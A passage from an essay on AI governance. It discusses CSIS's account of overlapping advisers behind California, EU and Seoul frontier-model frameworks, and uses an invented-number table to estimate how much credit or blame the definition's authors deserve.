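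CSIS gives the fullest account of how the same ideas reached several governments. It points to overlap in the people and organisations that worked on the frameworks between late 2023 and 2025, and rejects the explanation that the EU exported its rules (the "Brussels effect"). Some of the campaign groups that worked on both the EU's Code of Practice and American state bills shared philanthropic funders, whom CSIS does not name. State legislators also coordinated with one another.

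CSIS's two main examples are Yoshua Bengio, who went from supporting SB 1047 to working on the EU's Code, and Rishi Bommasani. Bommasani co-wrote the California Report, was a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency, and was first author on the Stanford report that introduced "foundation model". He is relevant to both arguments because he helped introduce an alternative term and was part of the network that later spread the frontier definition.

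Two examples are too few to show how large the overlap is, and officials do not always follow their advisers. But if CSIS is right, the researchers were harder to replace as a group than as individuals. Somebody with similar views could have taken over if Bengio had declined to chair a drafting group, but without the whole network, officials in California and Brussels would both have lost many of the same advisers.

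The overlap also means that an error the advisers shared could have entered California's law, the EU's Code and the Seoul commitments, so the three are not independent judgements that the definition was sound. CSIS adds that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent, so the agreement leaves out many people who might have defined the problem differently.

### How much credit the authors deserve

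A simple example with invented numbers shows why the timing matters. Suppose that policies based on the early definition prevent harm worth 10 points a year for ten years. The total is 100 points. If someone else would have supplied an equally good definition after two years, the authors deserve credit for only the first two years, or 20 points. If the later definition would have differed in quality, they also gain or lose the difference in the other eight:

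credit = (2 × early benefit) + 8 × (early benefit − later benefit)

| Assumption | Early benefit per year | Later benefit per year | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both definitions are equally good | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The early one is slightly better | 10 | 9 | 28 |
| The later one would have been better, but the early wording locks in | 10 | 13 | −4 |
| The later one would have been better, and legislators switch to it three years after it would have appeared | 10 | 13 | 11 |
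| Both do equal harm | −5 | −5 | −10 |

In the third row, the authors bring forward a useful policy but leave the world slightly worse off, because their wording blocks a better one. The fourth row uses the same two definitions, but legislators correct the wording after three years, which reduces the loss from 24 points to 9.

These results assume that someone else would certainly have supplied a definition within the decade. If there were a one-in-four chance that nobody would have, the expected credit in the first row would double to 40 points (three-quarters of 20 plus a quarter of 100). Even a modest chance that the researchers were irreplaceable can therefore matter more than their two-year head start.

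American states may already be settling on SB 53's wording, which is helpful if the wording is good. But legislators often have to choose terms before anyone understands a technology well, and the Institute for Law & AI warns of "governance misspecification", in which a law targets something that no longer corresponds to the law's goal. If a small model below the compute threshold helped someone carry out a massacre, a law that had reassured the public about large models might have done more harm than good.

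Such harm would count against the people who supplied the definition, and so would any neglect of discrimination or job losses that the definition caused. Being replaceable limits their blame as well as their credit. In the last row of the table they are responsible for 10 points of harm, but if nobody else would have proposed the definition, the figure would be 50. Researchers who answer criticism by saying that someone else would have written the same definition must give up most of the credit too.
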